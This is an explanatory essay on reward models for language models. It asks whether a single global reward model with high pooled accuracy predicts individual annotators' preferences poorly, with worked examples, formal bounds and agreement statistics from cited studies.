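# Does a single global reward model fail individual annotators when its overall accuracy is high?

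## Global reward models and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, scores a response to a prompt by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers train reward models on choices that people, called annotators, have made between pairs of AI responses, and then use the scores to bring a chatbot's answers closer to what people like. Most developers fit one reward model for everyone, called a global reward model. It has no information about whose choice it is predicting, and its developers usually judge it only by its overall accuracy, which is the share of held-out choices (choices kept back from training) that it predicts correctly.

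People disagree about what makes a good answer, so a global reward model may have high overall accuracy but predict some individuals' preferences badly. Since 2023, researchers have proposed personalised reward models, whose scores depend on the annotator. They still dispute whether these models predict individuals' preferences better, and whether better prediction leads to better answers for those individuals.

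### From choices to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type prompts and judge answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. The Chatbot Arena dataset used in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) contains 33,000 such conversations from 13,383 people, or about two and a half per person. PRISM, a dataset focused on values and controversial subjects, has annotators from many countries. Each person held five or six conversations and rated several responses from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues split each set of rated responses into all possible pairs (four responses give six pairs) and drop pairs with close ratings.

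The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a reward model and as a useful approximation of human preferences. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is then

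$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

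$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response that the annotator chose in the $i$-th of $N$ pairs. A pair in which the chosen response leads by one point adds 0.31 to the sum. If it trails by one point, it adds 1.31.

No term in the formula depends on the annotator, so the objective treats every comparison as if it came from the same reward function, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that when annotators disagree about the same pair and the model is free to take any value, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. If seven out of ten annotators prefer one response, the predicted probability is 0.7 and the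 score difference is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. The paper calls this majority voting, which is a little loose, because the fitted probability still reflects the size of the minority. That information is lost only when someone turns the probability into a decision. A real model can't fit every pair freely, because it sees many pairs only once and has to generalise from one prompt to another.

A global reward model fails most clearly when annotators are evenly split. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. Their choices pull the two responses' scores in opposite directions, so the scores end up nearly equal and the model is of no use to either person.

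### What developers do with the scores

A reward model can influence the policy, the language model that writes the responses, in several ways. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This needs no further training, but the policy has to generate N responses for every prompt instead of one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers adjust it to earn high scores and subtract a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

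$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from $\pi_0$'s. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

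Reward-guided decoding leaves the policy unchanged and steers it while it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the system takes the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest combined score,

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is a candidate token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that this is the realistic route to personalisation, because training a separate policy for each person costs too much and best-of-N is too slow. Cheaper hardware would weaken the argument, though for a service with millions of users it is hard to dismiss.

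Best-of-N depends only on which response ranks first. Reinforcement learning and reward-guided decoding also depend on the size of the differences between scores, and decoding requires sensible scores for unfinished responses too. Researchers ordinarily measure accuracy by checking only which of two finished responses has the higher score.

### Counting correct predictions

A prediction is correct when the response that the annotator chose has the higher score. Per-annotator accuracy is the share of correct predictions among one annotator's held-out choices, which is how Rezk and colleagues define it. Pooled accuracy is the same share with everybody's choices put together, as in the formula that Lee and colleagues use for their results. If annotator $u$ made $n_u$ of the $N$ held-out choices and the model has accuracy $A_u$ on them, then it gets $n_u A_u$ of that person's choices right, and

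$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u A_u}{N} = \sum_u \frac{n_u}{N}\,A_u.$$

Pooled accuracy is an average of the per-annotator accuracies, weighted by how many choices each person made. A pooled accuracy of 75 percent therefore guarantees that the model reaches at least 75 percent for at least one annotator, but it gives very little information about how accuracy varies between annotators. The model might reach 75 percent for everyone, or 95 percent for the people who made half of the choices and 55 percent for the rest.

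How accuracy is averaged matters when some annotators contribute far more choices than others. Suppose one annotator made 90 choices, of which the model predicts 72 correctly, and another made ten, of which it predicts five. The model is 80 percent accurate for the first annotator and 50 percent for the second. Its pooled accuracy over all 100 choices is 77 percent, but its average accuracy is 65 percent if each annotator counts equally. Both figures are correct, but papers do not always make clear which one they report.

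The same decision arises in training. The loss given above sums over choices, so a person with 500 choices has a hundred times the weight of a person with five. The personalised reward model in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) divides each person's loss by the number of choices that person made, which gives everyone equal weight. A comparison between LoRe and an ordinary global model therefore changes both the personalisation and the weighting, unless the experimenters reweight the global model as well.

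Accuracy measured separately for each person is noisy because most people supply few pairs. After filtering for people with at least five pairs and for prompts where taste plausibly matters, Ryan and colleagues have a median of 7 pairs per person on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. If the model's true accuracy were 70 percent for everyone, one person's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points with 7 pairs and about 10 with 22. These figures assume that all the pairs are used for testing and are independent of one another, but pairs derived from a single set of ratings are not independent. We should therefore expect measured accuracy to vary widely between people even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

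Measured accuracy also depends on whose label counts as correct. When several annotators judge the same pair, researchers can score the model against each person's choice or against the majority's. If five annotators split three to two on every pair, a model that always sides with the three scores 100 percent against the majority labels and 60 percent against the individual ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes merging labels by majority vote before training as common practice. A model trained on merged labels gets the same label for a 51–49 split as for a unanimous choice. The paper also computes each annotator's majority-vote accuracy, which is how often that person's choices match the majority's. This equals the accuracy that a perfect predictor of the majority would achieve for that annotator, and anyone for whom it is below one half counts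 as a minority annotator. On Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts, so there are generally only individual labels and no majority to score against.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes seen accuracy, measured on new pairs from people whose earlier choices were in the training data, from unseen accuracy, measured on people who were absent from it. The difference is often minor for a global model. But a personalised model has to infer an unseen person's preferences from a few choices, and seen accuracy doesn't measure how well it does this.

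### Ways to personalise

The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model on each person's choices, which works if the person has made enough of them. To share data between people, Dong and colleagues also test a single model that receives a user identifier before the prompt. Li and colleagues replace the identifier with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for each person. People who were not in the training data have neither an identifier nor a learned embedding, so Li and colleagues use a generic embedding for them.

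Several methods infer a person's tastes from a small set of their choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which passes a few choices through an encoder that outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable, a hidden summary of what the person likes. The reward model then uses that variable to score responses. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents a method of the same name (GPO) that uses in-context meta-learning. It trains a small separate network on many groups or individuals so that the network can predict the rest of a newcomer's preferences from a few examples without retraining.

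PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whatever lies closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted mixture of a few prototypes that the whole population shares. LoRe and PReF, the latter by Shenfeld and colleagues, drop the distances and write a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions,

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

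where each $\phi_k$ might capture something like brevity or formality, although training rather than a designer determines what it captures. Only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are personal, and PReF estimates them from 10 to 20 well-chosen questions. In LoRe the weights are never negative and add up to one, which rules out simply reversing one of the shared functions for a person who dislikes what it rewards.

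SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, uses a language model to write a short persona for each person. The model proposes reasons for the person's past choices, the system keeps the reasons that help predict the person's other choices, and the model writes the persona from them. The system then adds this persona, usually with a few of the person's past choices, to the judging model's prompt. All of these methods need labelled choices from the person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a ranker that uses a profile of the person's content instead of labelled choices.

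### Three questions

To tell whether a global model is much less accurate for some people than on average, researchers need its accuracy for each annotator and enough choices per person to distinguish real differences from noise. Low accuracy for one annotator does not necessarily mean there is a flaw in the model, since an annotator with low self-consistency, who would often choose differently if shown the same pair again, is hard for any model to predict.

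Even if a global reward model predicts some people's choices poorly, a personalised model may not predict them better. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor that knows whose choice it is predicting can always do at least as well, on average, as one that doesn't, but this assumes it already knows each person's preferences. A real model has to estimate them, and with only seven choices from a person, its estimate may be so poor that the global average is still the better guess. A fair comparison tests both models on the same held-out choices from the same people.

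Either model's accuracy may not predict what the policy does for a person, because accuracy is measured on pairs of existing responses, whereas people receive new ones. Bose and colleagues note that the annotators behind a published dataset are no longer available to judge new responses, so researchers use automatic judges, which also tend to favour majority tastes. Rezk and colleagues take an intermediate step by measuring policy accuracy, the share of a person's held-out pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. The score they use is the combined score from reward-guided decoding, rather than the reward model's score alone. They acknowledge that this still measures how well the policy ranks responses, not how well it writes them.

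Studies of the third question usually compare several reward models and report a rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose four reward models rank A, B, C, D by accuracy and B, A, D, C by how well the resulting policy serves people. The two orderings agree on four of the six pairs of models and disagree on two (A against B, and C against D). Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the distance each model moves between the orderings. Every model here moves one place, so the squared distances add up to 4, and the formula $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$ gives 0.6. The same data can therefore look weakly or fairly strongly related, depending on the measure. With so few models, such a result can also easily arise by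 chance, since nine of the 24 possible orderings have a tau of 0.33 or more.

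## How high pooled accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some people

Suppose 80 percent of annotators belong to one group and 20 percent to another, and everyone within a group has the same tastes. The groups prefer the same response on 70 percent of pairs and opposite responses on the other 30 percent. A global reward model that always predicts the larger group's choice is right every time for that group and 70 percent of the time for the smaller one. If every annotator judges the same number of pairs, the model's pooled accuracy is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70, or 94 percent. Its accuracy against majority-vote labels is 100 percent, which gives no sign that the smaller group exists.

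The people in the smaller group agree with the majority on 70 percent of pairs, so none of them would count as a minority annotator, meaning someone who disagrees with the majority on more than half of pairs.

Real annotators are also inconsistent. If everyone picks the response they like less 10 percent of the time, at random, the model's accuracy for the larger group falls to 90 percent. For the smaller group, it is 90 percent on the shared pairs and 10 percent on the opposed ones, which averages to 66 percent. Pooled accuracy is then 85.2 percent. No model can do better than 90 percent for anyone, because the slips are random. Perfect personalisation would therefore add 4.8 points to pooled accuracy, but 24 points for the smaller group and nothing for the larger.

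More generally, suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of annotators and opposes the majority on a share $d$ of pairs, and everyone slips with probability $e$. The room for personalisation (the gap between the global model's accuracy for a person and the best that the person's own consistency allows) is then $d(1-2e)$ for each member of the group, but closing that gap would raise pooled accuracy by only $s\,d(1-2e)$. If the smaller group were 5 percent of annotators instead of 20, its members would still lose 24 points each, but closing the gap would raise pooled accuracy by just 1.2 points. If everyone slipped on 30 percent of choices, each member's loss would shrink from 24 points to 12.

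### Choosing before and after the person is known

Barreto and colleagues begin with a more extreme case, in which 51 percent of people prefer one response to a subjective question and 49 percent prefer the other. A system with no information about who is asking can always give the first response, which disappoints the same 49 percent of people every time. It can also choose at random in proportion to these preferences, which disappoints everybody about half the time.

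They generalise this with a game. A player picks one of two responses, a random person then appears, and the player wins if that person prefers the response. Let $z$ be the probability that a given person prefers the first response. A player who must pick before seeing the person can do no better than follow the average, and wins with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}z,\,1-\mathbb{E}z)$. A player who sees the person first can follow that person's own leaning, and wins with probability $\mathbb{E}\max(z,1-z)$. The second is never smaller:

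$$\mathbb{E}\max(z,\,1-z)\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}z,\;1-\mathbb{E}z).$$

For each person, $\max(z,1-z)$ is at least $z$ and at least $1-z$. Averaging over people preserves both inequalities, so $\mathbb{E}\max(z,1-z)$ is at least the larger of $\mathbb{E}z$ and $1-\mathbb{E}z$.

If most of the probability favours the first response, the gain is the average of $\max(0,\,1-2z)$. Only people who lean towards the second response add to the gain, and they add more the more strongly they lean. On an opposed pair in the 80/20 example, a fifth of the annotators have $z = 0.1$, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 points. Opposed pairs make up 30 percent of the total, so the gain across all pairs is the 4.8 points found above. If nobody leans against the majority, the gain is zero, however noisy people's choices are.

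A 51/49 split among annotators is the worst case for a global model, but also the easiest to notice, because pooled accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 51 percent. High pooled accuracy can hide a large individual loss only if few annotators are affected or few pairs are disputed.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a related result about the reward model itself. When a model trains on several groups at once, it learns a blend of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the 80/20 example the blend lies four fifths of the way from the smaller group's preferences to the larger group's. They show that the distance between the parameters of the blended reward and those of a group's own reward is at least

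$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D},$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features that the model uses. With two groups $\epsilon$ is the same for both, so this minimum is four times as large for a group of 20 percent as for a group of 80 percent. It is a distance between parameters, though, and nothing in the lemma converts it into points of accuracy.

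### Why a global model does not always follow the majority

The 80/20 example assumes that a global model predicts whatever most people choose. This holds for a single pair of responses, because the best-fitting score difference reproduces the vote share. But a reward model gives each response a single score, so with three responses it has only two independent score differences to fit three vote shares, and it generally can't match them all.

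In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score.

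The reason lies in the condition for the lowest loss. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, and this requires, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)\;=\;\sum_{c}P(a\succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against the other responses, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone applied it to language models.

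*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which Borda count and majority vote produce different winners. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, five against green and two against blue, while blue wins 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. If green were removed, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

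Solving the equations for this example gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect, and it does lower pooled accuracy. The model gets 67 percent of the choices right, whereas the majority's ranking of blue, red, green would get 73 percent. But the model's ranking is two-thirds accurate for each of the five people, while the majority's ranking would be 100 percent accurate for three people and 33 percent accurate for the other two. The global model here is a compromise that is less accurate for the majority and more accurate for the minority. This fits the usual description of Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, as a rule that favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrow majority.

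Merging labels by majority vote before training removes this effect. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue wins two such votes, red one and green none, so the reward model puts blue first and its accuracy for the two dissenters returns to 33 percent.

Neither rule considers how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 to each of the 20 percent who need it and −1 to each of the others, including it is better on average, by 1.2 per student, but 80 percent of the choices go against it. A global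 model that learns to leave it out has high accuracy but seriously harms the students who need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a wide class of models of how people choose, even with only two types of user. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, which is not the case when some people need a response that others merely dislike.

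Actual reward models can't give every response an arbitrary score, and this restriction causes further failures. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and proved that a trained model can rank a pair of responses in the opposite order from every annotator. The same weights apply to all pairs, so fitting the pairs that dominate the loss can reverse the order of a pair on which all annotators agree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proposes a different way to fit the weights. On a real dataset with each annotator's labels, this method produced 16 percent fewer violations of majority or unanimous preferences than the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Some of a global model's errors therefore come from how it is fitted, and a better global model could remove them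 without using information about individual annotators.

### The cost of learning individual preferences

A real model has to learn each person's preferences from data, and Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how well it can do so. Suppose that $m$ randomly chosen people each make $n$ choices. For any one fixed model, let $L_S$ be its average loss on these choices and $L_D$ its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

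$$|L_D - L_S|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Requiring more confidence, meaning a smaller $\delta$, makes the term $g$ larger, but only slowly. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across choices by the same person, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across people, so it is large when the model suits some people much better than others. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, because more choices from the same people average out their mistakes and the luck of which pairs they saw, but those people may still be a poor sample of the population. The bound therefore approaches a positive constant as $n$ grows, but falls to zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as $m$ grows, even if each person makes only one choice.

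The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also applies to the global model's error rate. In the noisy 80/20 example, $V_{\text{within}}$ for this error rate is about 0.117 and $V_{\text{between}}$ is about 0.009. With 95 percent confidence, the measured error rate is within the following distance of the true one.

| People | Choices per person | Total choices | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
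| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |

A thousand choices from a thousand people give a tighter bound than a hundred thousand choices from a hundred people. Barreto and colleagues infer that, with a fixed budget, it is best to collect one choice each from as many people as possible. That is sound advice for estimating a loss over the population, but I would be wary of using it to build a dataset for personalisation, because a single choice reveals very little about a person's tastes. Halpern and colleagues describe results that favour collecting more than one. One comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, whereas two per person are enough to identify the mix of types under fairly mild conditions.

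A second bound covers the model that training actually selects. Its loss over the population is at most the loss of the best model in the class under consideration, plus a penalty for limited data. The penalty has the same form as before, except that $g$ becomes $\ln(2|C_\alpha|/\delta)$ and the variances are those of the most variable model in the class. $|C_\alpha|$ is the size of the class, counted by treating models as the same if their losses never differ by more than a small amount $\alpha$. (A further term in $\alpha$ pays for this rounding.)

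A class of personalised models contains every global model, since a personalised model can ignore who the person is. Its best member is therefore at least as good as the best global model, and may be much better if people disagree. But the class is larger, which raises the penalty. When everyone has the same preferences, the best personalised model is no better than the best global one, so personalisation only increases the penalty, and the model may need more data to reach the same accuracy. When people disagree, personalisation helps if the improvement in the best model outweighs the increase in the penalty. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, the advantage of personalisation grew with the diversity of preferences.

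How fast the penalty grows depends on the kind of personalisation. If 1,000 people each have a separate model, the logarithm of the class size is 1,000 times that of a single model, and the square-root part of the penalty rises about 32-fold for the same data. Methods that give people different weights on shared features avoid most of this increase, but they can represent only tastes that those features capture. Diversity among users makes personalisation more useful, and in this shared-feature design it also makes it easier to learn. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that if users are diverse enough to meet a certain condition, a simple greedy method has a bounded total loss over time, and with recorded data each halving of the error takes a roughly fixed number of extra examples. If the condition fails, the total loss keeps growing, though only logarithmically, for every method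 in a broad class.

### The case against aggregated preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should stop using a single reward signal. A model trained on everyone's choices serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and people in the minority on formality, detail and style get a model that is wrong for them on all three. The paper calls this "preference mediocrity", a reward that is suboptimal for nearly everyone. It also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But it concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, so we can't use the theorem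 to work out how inaccurate a global model is for anyone.

Whether a global model serves nearly everyone less well than it could depends on how many independent ways people's tastes differ. In the 80/20 example, the global model is the best possible one for four fifths of annotators. With three independent 60/40 splits, only 22 percent of people are in the majority on all three, and with ten splits, fewer than 1 percent are in the majority on all ten. Gârbacea's claim is right if tastes differ in many independent ways that often decide which response a person prefers, but wrong if only a few differences matter or if nearly everyone prefers the same response in most pairs.

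Gârbacea's claim that an aggregated reward model can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split is mistaken as stated. A Bradley-Terry model can distinguish them because its score differences reflect the size of the majority, but it can't tell an even split from general indifference. The claim partly holds for models trained on majority-vote labels.

The boldest claim is that personalisation is a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true in Barreto and colleagues' game, where a player who knows each person's preferences does at least as well for every one of them. Their bound doesn't guarantee it for a model that has to learn those preferences. In the noisy 80/20 example, a personalised model might already know that there are two groups, which pairs divide them and how often people make mistakes.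 It would then only have to work out each person's group from seven past choices, about two of which would be on pairs where the groups differ. Even with the best possible guesses, it would put 18 percent of the smaller group and 3.5 percent of the larger one in the wrong group. Average accuracy would rise from 66 to 85.7 percent for the smaller group and fall from 90 to 89.2 percent for the larger. Pooled accuracy would rise to 88.5 percent, and most people would call that a good trade, but accuracy for the misplaced members of the larger group would drop from 90 to 66 percent, leaving them much worse off.

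This calculation favours personalisation, because a real model would also have to discover the groups and the disputed pairs. A method that misplaced the same share of each group would have lower pooled accuracy than the global model if that share exceeded 20 percent.

Gârbacea answers the objection that personal data are scarce with methods that adapt from a few examples and small add-on modules that need little storage for each user. Both help, the first by limiting how much the model must learn about each person, as the bound suggests. Gârbacea also argues that unstable preferences require more sophisticated models. That is convincing where preferences shift with something observable, such as the task or the user's expertise. But random shifts reduce how much personalisation can help, and a more elaborate model only adds to the penalty. As evidence of substantial gains, Gârbacea cites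 improvements of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. LaMP does not test whether a reward model predicts people's choices between responses, so these improvements are little evidence about the accuracy of reward models.

### What the size of the gap depends on

Theoretical results show that a global model with high pooled accuracy can be much less accurate for some people, and that a personalised model with enough data would do better for them, but not that this happens to any particular model. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate reward models for each annotator, states as fact that a single global model degrades per-annotator accuracy even when its aggregate accuracy is high. It bases this on the best score on one benchmark of personal preferences and on a weak rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy. Neither result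 comes from comparing a model's pooled accuracy with its accuracy for each annotator on the same choices, so they support the claim less strongly than they appear to.

Pooled accuracy alone can't show whether a global model fails some annotators. In the noisy 80/20 example, the global model scores 85.2 percent, but personalisation could raise accuracy by up to 24 points for a fifth of the annotators. A global model would also score 85.2 percent if everyone had identical tastes and made mistakes in 14.8 percent of their choices, and then personalisation could add nothing. One way to tell these populations apart is to show people the same pairs twice. People in the first population would repeat their choice 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent in the second.

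## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Self-consistency, the share of choices a person repeats, limits how accurately any model can predict that person's choices. The maximum accuracy is usually somewhat higher than the self-consistency. In the noisy 80/20 example, people repeat 82 percent of their choices, but a model can predict up to 90 percent of them. The repeat rate is lower because a slip in either of two judgements can break the match, while the best possible prediction fails only when the person slips on the one choice being predicted.

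How much higher depends on which choices are unstable. Someone who repeats 68 percent of their choices may lean 80/20 on every pair, and then the ceiling is 80 percent. Or they may be certain about 36 percent of pairs and pick at random on the rest, and then it is only 68 percent. These are the extremes. If the two choices are independent, a self-consistency of $c$ puts the ceiling between

$$c \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2c-1}\right).$$

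A global model might be 60 percent accurate for each of two annotators. If one of them repeats 95 percent of their choices when asked again, a better model could gain at least 35 points. If the other repeats 55 percent, no model could be more than 66 percent accurate for that person, so a better model could gain at most 6 points.

Comparing different people's choices does not separate these cases, because two people may disagree through taste or because one of them slipped. Suppose two annotators have opposite preferences on a share $d$ of pairs and both slip at the same rate on every pair, so that each has self-consistency $c$. They then agree on a share $a$ of pairs, where

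$$a=(1-d)\,c+d\,(1-c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{c-a}{2c-1}.$$

When two annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, how much their tastes differ depends on how consistently each repeats their own choices. If each repeats 73 percent of their choices, their tastes may be identical. If each repeats 82 percent, they may have opposite preferences on 14 percent of pairs. If each repeats every choice, they may have opposite preferences on 27 percent.

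### Removing noise from labels

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in classifiers, such as those that flag toxic comments. Developers usually merge several annotators' labels into one "correct" label and score the classifier against it. Gordon and colleagues instead wanted to know what share of people would agree with the classifier's decision, setting aside people's labeling mistakes.

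"The Disagreement Deconvolution" defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. Some datasets repeat questions as an attention check, and the repeated answers can be used to estimate how often a label departs from the primary one. For a yes-or-no question with departure rate $p$, two answers from the same person differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so if 18 percent of repeats are mismatched, the rate is 10 percent. Where a dataset has no repeats, the method approximates the rate from patterns in the table of labels by item and annotator. It then estimates how the primary labels divide on each item and compares the classifier's decision with each primary label.

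Classifiers had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95 on a well-known test of toxicity detection. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that predicted every merged label perfectly would score only 0.73 against individual annotators' primary labels, which are their labels after the estimated noise is removed. Because of that step, careless labelling alone can't explain the lower score. The same correction made little difference for object recognition. A reward model scored against majority labels could have the same problem as the toxicity classifiers, but the size of the correction depends on the task, so it needs to be measured separately for people's choices between chatbot answers.

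### Agreement between annotators

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured agreement among labellers who chose between summaries of Reddit posts, in the TL;DR dataset that later work on personalisation often uses. Labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in the training data and 73 percent in the evaluations. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time on one set of comparisons, so the labellers weren't unusually careless. If everyone had the same tastes, mistakes on about 16 percent of choices would be enough to produce 73 percent agreement.

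The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent of the easiest. Agreement reached 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the disagreement without discussion probably came from details that one person had missed, though people also defer to each other in discussion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets built mostly from real users' requests. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. Annotators preferred different responses on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref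 and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Length was the most common, appearing in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses appeared in 14 and 24 percent. In other pairs, the responses differed in format or answered an ambiguous request in two reasonable ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

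That is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it. If four annotators had identical tastes and each made mistakes on 10 percent of choices, at least one would disagree with the others on 34 percent of pairs. With three annotators, it would be 27 percent. Both figures are close to the observed rates, although ties and the filtering make the comparison rough. Even when two responses visibly differ in length, an annotator who chose the shorter one might not choose it again. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is better evidence of real conflict.

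A global model's scores don't reveal which pairs are contested either. In theory, the difference between two responses' scores in a Bradley-Terry model reflects the vote share. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained such models on every annotator's label, the score differences were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

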